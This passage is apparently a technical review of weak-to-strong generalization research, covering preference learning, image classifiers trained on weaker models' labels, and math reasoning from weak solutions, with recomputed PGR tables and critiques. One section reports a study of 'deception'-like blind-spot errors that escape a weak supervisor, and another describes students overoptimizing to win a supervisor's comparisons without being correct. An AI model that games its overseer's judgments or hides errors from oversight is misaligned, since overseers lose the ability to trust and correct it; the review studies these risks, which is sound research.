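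All of these experiments use a fixed collection of responses. In ordinary RLHF, the assistant keeps writing new ones, and the reward model has to score responses unlike any it trained on. Afzali and colleagues also tested this setting by having a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student repeatedly write two new responses to a prompt and the half-billion-parameter weak supervisor pick one for the student to learn from. The student scored 55.1% on HH-RLHF, compared with 85.3% when a ready-made reward model about the same size as the supervisor picked the responses. On summaries, it scored 46.2% with the weak supervisor, worse than before preference training, and 66.9% with the ready-made model. Size cannot explain the difference, which the researchers attribute to the mismatch between the student's new responses and the older ones the supervisor had learned from.

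Of these experiments, this one comes closest to answering the question OpenAI left open about reinforcement learning. The weak supervisor produced useful labels for existing responses but failed as a guide to new ones.

### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

An average score does not show how confident a student is in its remaining errors. Confident errors matter more for oversight, particularly on questions where the supervisor is unsure and so cannot catch them. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) aims to count these confident errors. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model labeled preference pairs about harmful requests, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the labels. In half of the settings, the larger model learned by SFT on the responses that the smaller one chose. In the other half, a reward model was trained on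 the weak preferences, and the larger model was then trained against it by reinforcement learning, as in full RLHF.

Human labels on 5,000 held-out pairs served as the ground truth. The study measured preference accuracy and did not evaluate the finished assistants' responses. A model's "confidence" in the human-preferred response depended on how likely the model was to produce that response rather than the other one, averaged over the words. This differs from a reward model's score because a model can be likely to produce a response that it would score poorly. Osooli and colleagues counted an error as a blind spot if the strong model's confidence in the human-preferred response was below 0.25 while the weak model's was between 0.25 and 0.75. They call such errors "deception" but acknowledge that the measure does not establish intent.

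Blind spots made up 0.2% to 4.0% of errors after SFT and 1.9% to 45.7% after reinforcement learning, which gave the higher share in all four matched comparisons. Across the eight settings, the share also rose with the variance of the strong model's confidence over repeated rounds of weak labeling (rank correlation 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme setting). The researchers suggest using this variance as an early warning, but they did not test whether reducing it would prevent the errors.

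The evidence for that is thin, because the strong models got between 2,339 and 2,802 of the 5,000 pairs wrong, roughly what guessing would give. When a model that is guessing becomes more confident, it makes more confident errors, so one would expect some correlation regardless of the supervisor. The published figures also conflict. In the setting with the 45.7% share, the counts of confident errors imply a standard deviation in the model's confidence of at least 0.16, but the paper gives 0.117. The study provides a useful definition of a failure worth looking for, but little reliable information about how often it happens in students that have learned the task.

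The paper also gives a theoretical limit on the student's error. If R is the supervisor's average squared error and M is the average squared disagreement between supervisor and student, the student's average squared error is at most (√R + √M)². For example, if R = 0.04 and M = 0.01, the limit is 0.09. The researchers break R and M down into bias, variance and covariance, which led them to variance as a possible warning sign. The limit is never lower than R, so it restricts how much worse than its supervisor a student can be but cannot show that the student is better.

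### Preference optimization on tasks with checkable answers

A reward model used to judge an assistant trained on another model's preferences may share that model's biases. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) avoided this problem on two of its three tasks. It compared the final number with the correct answer for grade-school mathematics problems and ran the code for database queries. It used GPT-4o as a judge only on the third task, which was to follow safe instructions and refuse unsafe ones.

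They also used weak supervision at both stages of training. In the main mathematics experiment, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma wrote worked solutions, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral trained on them with SFT. Another copy of Gemma then compared pairs of Mistral's solutions, and Mistral trained on those comparisons with DPO. The first stage gave the usual weak-to-strong result: on every task, the student beat its supervisor but fell well short of the same model trained on correct solutions.

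The second stage widened that gap instead of narrowing it. Accuracy was 35.9% after one round of DPO and 34.1% after four. Errors in Gemma's comparisons caused the problem, since DPO improved the same flawed starting model when the researchers replaced Gemma's choices with perfectly accurate ones. Three modified versions of DPO, including two designed for noisy preferences, did not help either.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a dilemma in choosing β. A small β lets the student change a lot, and it soon learns to produce solutions that win Gemma's comparisons without being correct, which is called overoptimization. A large β prevents this but also keeps the student close to a starting model that has already learned Gemma's mistakes. When the comparisons are accurate, a small β works best.

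Their results also support Afzali and colleagues' use of confidence, this time with exact scoring. One round of DPO on all of Gemma's comparisons gave 32% accuracy, while one round on only the 15% Gemma was most confident about gave 36%. The four rounds over which scores fell already used this filter, so it reduced the damage but did not make repeated DPO worthwhile.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the weak comparisons to edit the training solutions. Each round has the following steps:

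1. Split the current solutions into two halves and train a copy of the student on each.
2. Have each copy write new solutions to the problems in the other half. A model tends to repeat the errors in solutions it has trained on, so it does better on problems it has not seen.
3. Have the weak supervisor compare each new solution with the existing one, and replace the existing one if the supervisor picks the new one. At most 15% of the solutions change in a round, starting with the most confident choices.
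4. Train a fresh copy of the pretrained student on the edited set.

Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 36.5% after the first round to 38.5% after the third, then fell to 37.9% after the fourth. The method beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size, including one in which a 7-billion-parameter model supervised a 70-billion-parameter one. Restarting the student each round lets it change a great deal without drifting further each time toward whatever wins the comparisons.

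The weak supervisor's comparisons helped with label refinement. When Ye and colleagues replaced solutions without consulting the supervisor, performance fell on every task. Similar comparisons between new and existing solutions did not help when used for DPO, where accuracy still fell to 34.8% by the fourth round.

Finally, they replaced the small model with people working under time limits. Online workers had one to two minutes to write a response to each of 1,000 everyday instructions, and up to a minute for each comparison. Over two rounds, GPT-4o's ratings of a 70-billion-parameter student rose steadily with label refinement. With DPO, they leveled off, or rose slowly if β was large. This is a rare test with real human errors, but the errors were mild. The pattern resembled the simulations with poor solutions and accurate comparisons, which suggests that the workers could still tell good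 responses from bad ones even without time to write good ones.

### Preference accuracy and assistant quality

Tao and Li present their findings as contradicting OpenAI's. They argue that human preferences are too noisy for accuracy in predicting them to be a good measure, and that the quality of the assistant's responses matters instead. The first point has some merit, since a student that disagrees with people only about nearly equal responses loses accuracy without becoming a meaningfully worse judge. Accuracy also spans a narrow range in Afzali and colleagues' results. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor agreed with the original labels 65.7% of the time, only about three points more than one with half a billion parameters.

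Even so, the newer work does not overturn the 2023 finding, because it measures something else. OpenAI measured how much of the gap in predicting human preferences a student reward model recovers. Tao and Li trained no student reward model, and their students did as well with weak labels as with human ones. Human labels set the ceiling for performance gap recovered (PGR), so no gap remained to explain.

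A small model's labels might also match human ones on HH-RLHF for a simpler reason. The model learned from tens of thousands of human judgments, and averaging over many raters smooths out some of their individual inconsistencies. That makes it a useful, cheap annotator, which is the use that Tao and Li, and Afzali and colleagues, mainly have in mind. Such a match is much less informative about oversight of superhuman systems, where the concern is that people will consistently make the same mistakes, which averaging does not remove.

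The more demanding tests gave results closer to OpenAI's. Weak preferences were a poor guide to an assistant's new responses in Afzali and colleagues' experiment, and they reduced mathematical accuracy in Ye and colleagues'. Both experiments used forms of DPO, and Ye and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning with a separate reward model might give different results. None of these studies ran a complete direct test, which would train the same reward model once on weak preferences and once on human ones, measure the accuracy of both versions, train an assistant against each, and have reliable judges compare the assistants.

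## Image classifiers trained on a weaker classifier's labels

Image classification is a cleaner test than chat preferences because people agree far more readily on whether a photograph shows a fire truck than on which of two responses is better. Burns and colleagues also used images to repeat their experiment without the pretraining leakage that affects language models. Image models trained on a weaker classifier's labels (the "students") outperform that classifier, both in OpenAI's experiments and in other researchers'. The best-known claim is that students can even outperform models trained on correct labels, but the students behind that claim had the correct labels too.

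### AlexNet as supervisor and DINO as student

The 2023 experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on ImageNet's labeled training set. Burns and colleagues had it label photographs from the validation set, which it had not trained on. They used 40,000 of these to train the students and 10,000 to test them.

The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that uses unlabeled pictures to train a network to give similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. Burns and colleagues left the networks unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of each. The classifier scores each category with a weighted sum of the network's features, which are the numbers the network computes from a picture.

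AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. The smaller student, ResNet-50, scored 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on correct ones, so its PGR is (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6), or about 58%. The larger student, ViT-B/8, scored 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so its PGR is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 42%. ViT-B/8 improved on AlexNet by more than ResNet-50 did, but its PGR is lower because its gap was much wider.

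This setup avoids leakage because nothing in DINO's pretraining links a picture to the name of what it shows. The networks still learn a lot about objects. According to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), the parts of a picture that a DINO network attends to closely resemble outlines of the objects in it. The setup is one of the clearest cases of elicitation in the literature because AlexNet's labels mainly attach names to groups of pictures that the features already separate, and occasional wrong names do limited damage.

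In the same survey, ViT-B/8 with a linear classifier scored 80.1% on ImageNet when DINO came out, well above the 74.9% ceiling here. This is probably because the ceiling was trained on 40,000 photographs, or about 40 per category, while the full training set has more than a thousand per category. The lower figure is still the right ceiling because the student also had only 40,000 photographs. Using 80.1% would cut the student's PGR to 32%.

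The experiment does not address the other weakness of the comparison, which is that future models will probably imitate human errors easily. A linear classifier on fixed features can copy AlexNet's mistakes only to the extent that those features predict them. If AlexNet confuses two dog breeds because of a quirk of its own, a DINO student may be unable to learn the confusion.

Other researchers have obtained the basic result with the same pair of models. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) reports an accuracy above 64.2% for ViT-B/8 after two changes to the training. The first change was to the loss. The usual loss penalizes a student heavily for nearly ruling out a category that the supervisor considers possible. The new one instead penalizes it for favoring a category that the supervisor considers unlikely, so the student is penalized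 less for settling on one of several categories the supervisor finds plausible. The second change was to make the student a weighted average of 100 linear classifiers instead of a single one. It is unclear which change helped. The gain depends on familiar pictures. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that students did worse than their supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

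Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, tested how the gap between supervisor and student affects PGR. They retrained AlexNet's final layer for different numbers of steps to produce supervisors of varying accuracy for a single DINO student with a ceiling of 74%. PGR was high when the supervisor was close to the ceiling and fell steadily as the gap widened. PGR had followed the same pattern in chess, but on the language tests it rose with the size of the student.

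### Several specialist supervisors

To address a wide gap between supervisor and student, Liu and Alahi replace the single supervisor with several specialists. They divided ImageNet's categories among two, four or eight AlexNet supervisors, with each of the eight covering 125 categories. The student was a linear classifier on DINOv2, a successor to DINO.

The difficulty is deciding which specialist should label a picture, since that requires already knowing roughly what the picture shows. Their method relies on the student for this:

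1. Train the student on labels from one AlexNet that covers all 1,000 categories.
2. For each picture, choose the specialist whose label is closest to the student's current prediction.
3. Discard labels that conflict too much with the predictions of the students trained so far. In the experiments, agreement meant falling within the top three categories.
4. Train the student on the remaining labels, then repeat with narrower specialists.

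If the specialists were chosen using the correct answers, each doubling of their number would raise the accuracy of the combined labels by more than 5 points. Choosing them by the student's predictions gave about two-thirds of that gain. With eight specialists and the filter, PGR was more than 15% higher than with a single supervisor. Gains were similar on DomainNet, a dataset of everyday objects in six visual styles, with one specialist per style.

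Part of the ImageNet gain comes from the student, which chooses a specialist for each picture. A specialist can assign only its own 125 categories, so this choice rules out the other 875. The final label therefore combines the student's rough prediction with a weak model's finer distinction. The confidence loss similarly mixes the student's predictions into its training target, and it has the same limitation. If the student confidently puts a picture in the wrong group, no specialist in that group can correct it.

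Labeling by specialists is nevertheless closer to real oversight than labeling by a single weak model, because people also divide work by expertise. It would be closer still if the specialists could decline to label images outside their field, as a cardiologist would decline to judge a bridge design.

### Knowledge distillation

Some of these gains have an older explanation from work on knowledge distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015. A large network (the teacher) labels data with probabilities, and a smaller one (the student) learns to reproduce them. The usual aim is a model that needs less computation but performs almost as well. Probabilities contain more information than a single category. If a photograph of a husky gets 70% for "husky", 25% for "wolf" and almost nothing for "fire truck", the student can learn that huskies look more like wolves than like fire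 trucks. Researchers often flatten the probabilities with a setting called the temperature, so that the smaller values have more influence.

Distillation from a weaker teacher also predates OpenAI's experiment. In 2018, Furlanello and colleagues distilled networks into others of the same size, and in 2020 Yuan and colleagues studied "reversed" distillation, in which the teacher is the weaker network. To separate the effect of distillation from weak-to-strong generalization, Liu and Alahi repeated their experiments with labels that name a single category and carry no extra information, and their method still helped.

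In the strict weak-to-strong experiment, the student trains without the correct labels, whereas in ordinary distillation it usually trains on both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities. This difference is decisive for anyone using the experiment as a model of human oversight.

### Vision Superalignment with and without correct labels

*Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes both kinds of experiment. It reports that a strong model trained with a weak supervisor's help can outperform one trained on the whole dataset with correct labels. As a weak-to-strong result, this would mean a PGR above 100%.

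The evidence for the claim comes from students trained on both the correct labels and the weak supervisor's predictions. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 categories, these students scored 0.6 to 2.1 percentage points higher than the same networks trained on correct labels alone. On ImageNet, the gains were 0.3 to 0.7 points. In the CIFAR-100 pair with the largest gain, the student, ResNet110, scored 74.80% when trained on correct labels alone and 76.86% when also trained on the predictions of a supervisor that scored 71.72%.

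That finding is useful for training image models, but much of it comes from distillation in general. Plain distillation had already taken ResNet110 to 76.45% accuracy. *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* (2026) uses a weak teacher for a similar purpose in ordinary supervised training, and drops the teacher once the student catches up. The project page reports that classifiers reached target accuracies up to 4.8 times sooner, measured in passes over the data. Training with all the correct labels avoids the oversight problem, so these experiments show only that a weak model can assist good supervision, not replace it.

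In the other experiments, Guo and colleagues gave students only the weak supervisor's predictions. These are the ones to compare with the 2023 results. Their published accuracies imply the following PGRs:

| Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Plain distillation | Adaptive loss | Ceiling | PGR, plain | PGR, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: ShuffleNet-V1 → WRN-40-2 | 72.40% | 76.45% | 76.66% | 77.20% | 84% | 89% |
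| CIFAR-100: ShuffleNet-V2 → ResNet32×4 | 74.44% | 78.27% | 79.04% | 79.90% | 70% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100: ShuffleNet-V1 → ResNet32×4 | 72.40% | 77.92% | 78.48% | 79.90% | 74% | 81% |
| CIFAR-100: MobileNet-V2 → VGG13 | 66.85% | 72.13% | 72.93% | 75.26% | 63% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100: MobileNet-V2 → ResNet50 | 66.85% | 73.32% | 74.67% | 80.43% | 48% | 58% |
| ImageNet: ResNet50 → ViT-B | 80.36% | 82.32% | 82.51% | 83.53% | 62% | 68% |
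| iNaturalist: ResNet50 → ViT-B | 67.42% | 71.57% | 71.99% | 75.28% | 53% | 58% |

Every student beat its supervisor, but none reached its ceiling. With the adaptive loss, the study's new method, students fell short by 0.5 to 5.8 points. Among the CIFAR-100 pairs, the method's PGR fell as the gap between supervisor and ceiling widened, from 89% at 4.8 points to 58% at 13.6, in line with Liu and Alahi's result for AlexNet.

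Students did worse when trained to match the teacher more closely. FitNet, an older distillation method, trains the student to reproduce the teacher's internal features. When the weak teacher was the only source of supervision, FitNet did worse than plain distillation in all seven teacher-student pairs. Guo and colleagues suggest that a weak network's features may mislead a strong student more than its predictions do.

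### Labels on familiar pictures and students without pretraining

These PGRs are probably too high to compare directly with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's supervisors labeled only data they had not trained on. Guo and colleagues describe no such split, and in ordinary distillation the teacher labels the same pictures it trained on. A network often remembers the correct labels of its training pictures, so a supervisor that labels them again would pass some of the ground truth to the student. For example, a supervisor that gets 72% of new pictures right might get 90% of its training pictures right. A student that scores 78% after learning from those labels would have had a much better supervisor than the 72% suggests.

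The CIFAR-100 students were also trained from scratch, so they had no prior knowledge to elicit. Elicitation therefore cannot explain why they beat their supervisors, though it fits the DINO students. The CIFAR-100 students may have benefited from a better network design, the extra information in the supervisor's probabilities, or correct labels that the supervisor had memorized.

This matters for theories that treat pretraining as essential. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of partly pretrained versions of two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. Students began to beat their supervisors only after enough pretraining. Yao and colleagues limit their argument to language models and acknowledge that theory allows gains without pretraining under particular conditions. In their mathematical model,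 the task is so hard that a network trained from scratch fails even with correct labels. CIFAR-100 is not that hard, since the ceiling networks reached 75% to 80% accuracy from scratch.

The ViT-B students are closer to those in the DINO experiment because they were also pretrained without labels, by reconstructing hidden parts of ImageNet pictures, so they did have latent knowledge. Their PGR on ImageNet was 68%, compared with 42% for the DINO ViT-B/8, but the two experiments differed in other ways. The supervisor was 3 points below the ceiling instead of 18, the researchers trained the whole network instead of a linear classifier, and the supervisor may have labeled pictures it had already seen.

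A few of the study's other tests hardly count as weak-to-strong. In some runs on few-shot learning, where a model must recognize new categories from a handful of examples, the weak teachers scored 65.26% and 66.51%, both higher than the 65.08% the student scored without their help.

### The adaptive loss

Guo and colleagues adapted the confidence loss from 2023. They left out its balancing step and simply took the student's most probable category as its answer. They then replaced the weight α, which is the same for every item, with a weight β that depends on the picture:

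L = (1 − β) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + β · CE(f(x), h(x))

β = exp(CE(f(x), h(x))) / [exp(CE(f(x), h(x))) + exp(CE(f(x), v(x)))]

For picture x, the student's category probabilities are f(x) and its top category is h(x). The supervisor's are w(x) and v(x). CE is cross-entropy, as before.

The weight simplifies considerably. Cross-entropy against a single category is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives that category, and exponentiating it leaves 1 divided by the probability. If p_max is the student's probability for its own top category and p_w its probability for the supervisor's top category, then

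β = (1 / p_max) / (1 / p_max + 1 / p_w) = p_w / (p_w + p_max)

Since p_w cannot exceed p_max, β is at most 0.5. It equals 0.5 when the two models agree and shrinks as the student disagrees more confidently.

Guo and colleagues describe the opposite behavior. They wanted β to reflect confidence, so that a student could put its own prediction ahead of the supervisor's guidance when that was warranted. Reversing the signs of the exponents would achieve this, because β would become p_max / (p_w + p_max):

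| Student's view of the picture | β as printed | β with signs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for its own choice, 5% for the supervisor's | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 40% for its own choice, 30% for the supervisor's | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Same choice as the supervisor | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose the supervisor assigns 60% to "wolf" and 30% to "husky", while the student assigns 90% to "husky" and 5% to "wolf". The printed formula makes the blended training target 57% wolf and 34% husky, so training pushes a confident student toward the supervisor's answer. Reversing the signs makes the target 96% husky.

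The article does not make clear which version produced the results. Guo and colleagues report that β equals 0.5 for more and more pictures as training goes on, which they attribute to the student coming to agree with the supervisor's correct labels, but this would happen with either version. The simplest explanation is a misprint, but the printed version could also work reasonably well, since it is close to plain distillation where the models disagree and makes the student more confident where they agree. Liu and Alahi's filter likewise favors labels that are already plausible given the student's predictions.

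When students had only weak labels, the adaptive loss scored just 0.1 to 0.4 points higher than the original confidence loss. Guo and colleagues also found it less sensitive to its settings. It has no α to choose, which is useful in weak supervision because nobody has correct labels to tune it with.

### CLIP students on DomainNet

In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested both confidence losses in a stricter setup, with CLIP as the student. CLIP learned to match pictures from the web with their captions. It turns pictures and text into lists of numbers that can be compared directly, so it can classify a picture without further training by checking whether the picture is closer to "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat".

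The task was to sort DomainNet's pictures into 345 categories, separately for each of its six styles, which range from photographs to quick drawings. Li and colleagues trained smaller vision networks as supervisors on one set of correctly labeled pictures and had them label another set, so the weak labels contained the errors the supervisors make on unfamiliar pictures. Leakage is again a problem in this experiment, though, because web captions often name the object in the picture.

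| Student's training | Average accuracy | PGR from the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, plain distillation | 61.1% | 32% |
| Linear classifier, adaptive loss | 60.7% | 28% |
| Linear classifier, original confidence loss | 54.0% | −55% |
| Class prototypes, plain distillation | 64.7% | 78% |

The supervisors averaged 58.5% and the ceiling was 66.5%. The confidence loss, which had worked well on yes-or-no questions, left students below their supervisors. It did worst on infographics, where the student scored 18.4% and the supervisor 31.7%, and on quick drawings, where the student scored 30.6% and the supervisor 46.7%. A student that is often wrong at the start may become more confident in its mistakes when it trains on its own answers. The adaptive loss avoided this collapse but did no better than plain distillation. On another dataset, OfficeHome, it beat plain distillation by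 about 2 points, so its benefit seems to depend on the data.

The averages also obscure the results on photographs, where PGR is meaningless because the supervisor scored 85.10% and the ceiling was 85.34%, a gap of 0.24 points. The student trained with plain distillation scored 83.66%, a PGR of −600%, and the prototype student scored 85.41%, a PGR of 129%.

Li and colleagues propose a student that classifies images using class prototypes, which are lists of numbers that each represent a category. The student assigns each image to the category whose prototype is most similar. Each prototype starts as CLIP's representation of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". Training adjusts the prototypes so that the student's probabilities match the supervisor's, and leaves the rest of CLIP unchanged. The method uses the standard knowledge-distillation loss, so the improvement comes from the classifier's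 design rather than from better handling of wrong labels.

The supervisor's contribution is less clear. The prototype student can already classify images before it sees any weak labels, and the study does not report its accuracy at that point. On clip art, Li and colleagues tried five supervisors with accuracies from 51.3% to 69.5%, and the resulting prototype students all scored between 71.8% and 72.5%. Since an 18-point difference in supervisor accuracy changed the student's score by less than a point, most of that score probably comes from CLIP. The results on quick drawings fit this explanation, because CLIP does poorly on them without further training and the prototypes did slightly worse there than a linear classifier with plain distillation.

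The starting point cannot be the whole explanation, however, because prompt tuning uses the same text knowledge and averaged only 60.8% with plain distillation. Li and colleagues' prompt tuning keeps the category names and learns the words around them. Prototypes may do better because they preserve more of what CLIP learned in pretraining, or because training on the weak labels improves them in ways it doesn't improve prompts. CLIP's accuracy before that training would help distinguish these explanations.

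### Models that write about pictures

All of these students assign images to a fixed list of categories. Many current vision-language models describe a picture or answer open questions about it, and almost no published work seems to test them in a strict weak-to-strong experiment. Li and colleagues mention several such models but chose classification because it makes simulated experiments and benchmarks easier to design. *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* also covers image generation, but there too the weak teacher only supplements ordinary training.

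Describing images would be a harder test than classifying them, because a small model's description can be mostly right and still mention an object that is not there. A student could learn this error from its supervisor even if it recognizes every object correctly when choosing from a list. Liu and Alahi say they do not know whether their results carry over to language, generation or reward modeling.

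## Mathematical reasoning learned from a weaker model's solutions

A model solving a mathematics problem has to write out its reasoning and produce its own answer, rather than choose from a list as an image classifier does. When a large model trains on all of a smaller model's solutions, it recovers much less of the performance gap than it typically did on yes-or-no questions. It does far better when it trains on only a selection of those solutions, or when it writes its own and researchers check them against the smaller model's answers. One prominent result, a recovery of about 94%, comes from an experiment that used correct answers to select the training solutions.

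### Errors inside a solution

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) reports the first detailed test. The difficulty is that the weak supervisor's solutions can be wrong. In one problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice that number. The weak supervisor missed the word "twice" and wrote that John has 10 + 5 = 15 roommates, when the right answer is 2 × 10 + 5 = 25.

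In naive fine-tuning, the student learns to predict each word of this solution from the problem and the words before it. Its loss is

L = − Σ log p(word t | problem, words 1 to t − 1)

summed over all the words. The supervisor's error sits in a single step, where it leaves out the doubling. The rest follows correctly, because once the text reads "10 + 5 =", the right next number is 15. The loss makes no distinction between the wrong step and the sound ones.

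The confidence loss from OpenAI's language tests needs a small set of possible labels, so it does not apply directly here. It also relies on the student's predictions differing from the weaker model's, and a student given "10 + 5 =" would predict 15 too. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for a different method.

A random guess is also almost never the right answer to a word problem, whereas a coin flip gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. A supervisor that solves only a quarter of the word problems therefore has considerable ability, but three-quarters of the solutions it writes for the student end in a wrong answer, and some of the rest reach the right answer through faulty steps.

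### Keeping the answers on which two models agree

Yang and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the student. The supervisors were Llama2-7b, Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b (the number before "b" is the size in billions of parameters). The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set from competitions. As in OpenAI's experiment, each supervisor trained on correct solutions to half of the training problems and then generated solutions to the other half. The student received only this second half, with the supervisor's solutions.

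The first stage of their method filters the solutions by agreement:

1. The supervisor solves every problem in the second half.
2. The student, before any training, solves the same problems. Its prompt contains four of the supervisor's solutions, picked at random, as examples.
3. The researchers keep only the problems on which the two final answers match.
4. They fine-tune one copy of the student on the supervisor's solutions to these problems, another on the student's own solutions, and a third on both.

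On GSM8K, the researchers added a second round. They had the first two copies solve the problems again and kept only the answers that matched.

Agreement is a good test of correctness because wrong answers to open questions rarely match. If the supervisor solves 25% of the problems, the prompted student solves 56%, and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 14% of the problems and both are wrong on 33%. If two wrong answers match one time in 20, the models give the same wrong answer on about 1.7% of the problems, so roughly 89% of matching answers are right. The actual figure with Gemma-2b was 88%. Agreement would be a much weaker test on yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match, or between models that tend to make the same mistakes.

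The filter checks answers, not steps. When GPT-4o reviewed a sample of the Gemma-2b solutions that passed, it found that 73% had no errors and about one in seven had a correct answer but flawed reasoning. The filter also needs a final answer that a program can compare, which an essay or a safety argument doesn't have.

*Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025) uses agreement between supervisor and student to train a classifier that selects weak data. The positive examples are answers on which the two agreed, and the negative examples are the student's answers where they disagreed. With a half-billion-parameter supervisor, average PGR rose from about 30% to about 50%, but only one of the eight tasks in that average was GSM8K. In reinforcement learning, *SwS* (2025) drops problems on which the student and a weaker teacher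 consistently disagree.

### Four examples in the prompt

The results for the weakest GSM8K supervisor, Gemma-2b, show where the student's improvement came from. Yang and colleagues' published PGRs imply a ceiling of 71.95%, which gives the following figures:

| Llama2-70b, supervised by Gemma-2b | GSM8K accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b itself | 25.17% | 0% |
| Naive fine-tuning on all weak solutions | 29.04% | 8% |
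| Weak solutions that pass the agreement filter | 42.91% | 38% |
| Weak solutions with correct answers | 46.40% | 45% |
| No training, four weak solutions in the prompt | 56.48% | 67% |
| All of the student's own solutions | 58.61% | 71% |
| Own solutions that pass the filter, first round | 59.21% | 73% |
| Own solutions that pass the filter, second round | 60.12% | 75% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions (ceiling) | 71.95% | 100% |

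Naive fine-tuning barely helped, and the supervisor's wrong answers explain only part of the failure. As a diagnostic, the researchers trained a student only on weak solutions that ended in the correct answer, which a strict weak-to-strong experiment would not allow. That student still scored 10 points lower than a student that was not fine-tuned but had four weak solutions in its prompt. Faulty steps don't seem to explain the difference either, since GPT-4o found errors about equally often in the supervisor's and the student's agreed solutions. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from solutions in its own style. A large model that imitates a small one's solutions may also lose some of its ability to reason.

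The agreement filter added little once the student was writing the solutions. With Gemma-2b as the supervisor, training on all of the student's own solutions gave 58.61% accuracy, and filtering them first gave 59.21%, a difference of eight problems in a test of 1,319. Gemma-2b's main contribution in this stage was the four examples. The filter helped somewhat more with the better supervisors, adding 2.6 points with Llama2-7b and 3.1 with Mistral-7b.

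Llama2-70b scored 18.35% when the prompt told it to think step by step but contained no examples. When the prompt included four randomly chosen solutions from a model that is usually wrong, it scored 56.48%. Llama2-70b must already have been able to solve these problems, and the examples probably taught it little more than what a solution should look like. With four more carefully chosen examples, it reached 64.06% without any training, and fine-tuning on its own filtered solutions then added only 0.7 points. Yang and colleagues point out that choosing good examples is hard when nobody has the correct answers. Even so, researchers should ask how much a good prompt alone would have achieved in every experiment of this kind.

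In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a weak model's text without changing the stronger model's weights. Their trained weak model takes turns reasoning with the stronger model while the stronger model is answering.

### Preference pairs from the supervisor's errors

The second stage makes use of the weak solutions that the first stage discards. It starts from the student trained on both kinds of solution, which writes 10 new solutions to each problem. If at least six share the same final answer, the researchers treat that answer as correct, and otherwise they drop the problem. They then build a preference pair that always includes the supervisor's solution:

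- If the supervisor's answer matches the majority, its solution is the preferred one, and one of the student's minority solutions is the rejected one.
- If the supervisor's answer differs, its solution is the rejected one, and one of the student's majority solutions is the preferred one.

In the roommates problem, the student's majority answer was 25. The preferred solution doubles Bob's 10 roommates and adds five, and the rejected one is the supervisor's "10 + 5 = 15". This pair trains the student against overlooking "twice".

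With Gemma-2b as supervisor, DPO on these pairs raised GSM8K accuracy from 56.03% to 64.52%, a PGR of 84%. The 8.5-point gain overstates what the second stage added, because the starting student, trained on both the supervisor's solutions and its own, scored 4 points lower than a copy trained only on its own solutions. The gain over that copy is 4.4 points. Yang and colleagues chose the lower-scoring student because its solutions were more varied. Given 10 attempts per problem, it found the right answer 85% of the time, compared with 80% for the other copy.

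The supervisor's solutions seem to matter. In a test with Llama2-7b as supervisor, the researchers built pairs only from the student's own solutions, preferring majority answers over minority ones. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, whereas pairs with the supervisor's solutions had raised it by 3.6. A model gains little from learning to prefer answers it already gives most often. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that students got worse when retrained on labels from an already trained student.

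It is less clear that the student learned from the content of the errors. When the supervisor is usually wrong, in most pairs the preferred solution is the student's and the rejected one is the supervisor's. The student could score well by learning to avoid the supervisor's style, which would undo some of the damage from imitating it in the first stage. Pairing the student's solutions with the supervisor's correct and incorrect ones in equal numbers would help separate the two effects. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends learning from a weak model's failures to tasks that require a series of actions.

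### Competition problems

The next table gives results for all three supervisors. The second stage here uses ORPO, a variant of DPO that also trains the student to reproduce the preferred solution. The ceilings and two of the MATH supervisor scores are back-calculated from the published PGRs.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Naive | Best of stage one | Stage two, ORPO | Ceiling | PGR, naive | PGR, stage two |
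|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: Gemma-2b | 25.2% | 29.0% | 60.1% | 63.9% | 72.0% | 8% | 83% |
| GSM8K: Llama2-7b | 33.8% | 42.4% | 63.8% | 68.2% | 72.0% | 22% | 90% |
| GSM8K: Mistral-7b | 59.5% | 61.3% | 68.4% | 72.2% | 72.0% | 15% | 102% |
| MATH: Llama2-7b | 4.4% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 15.0% | 17.8% | 10% | 79% |
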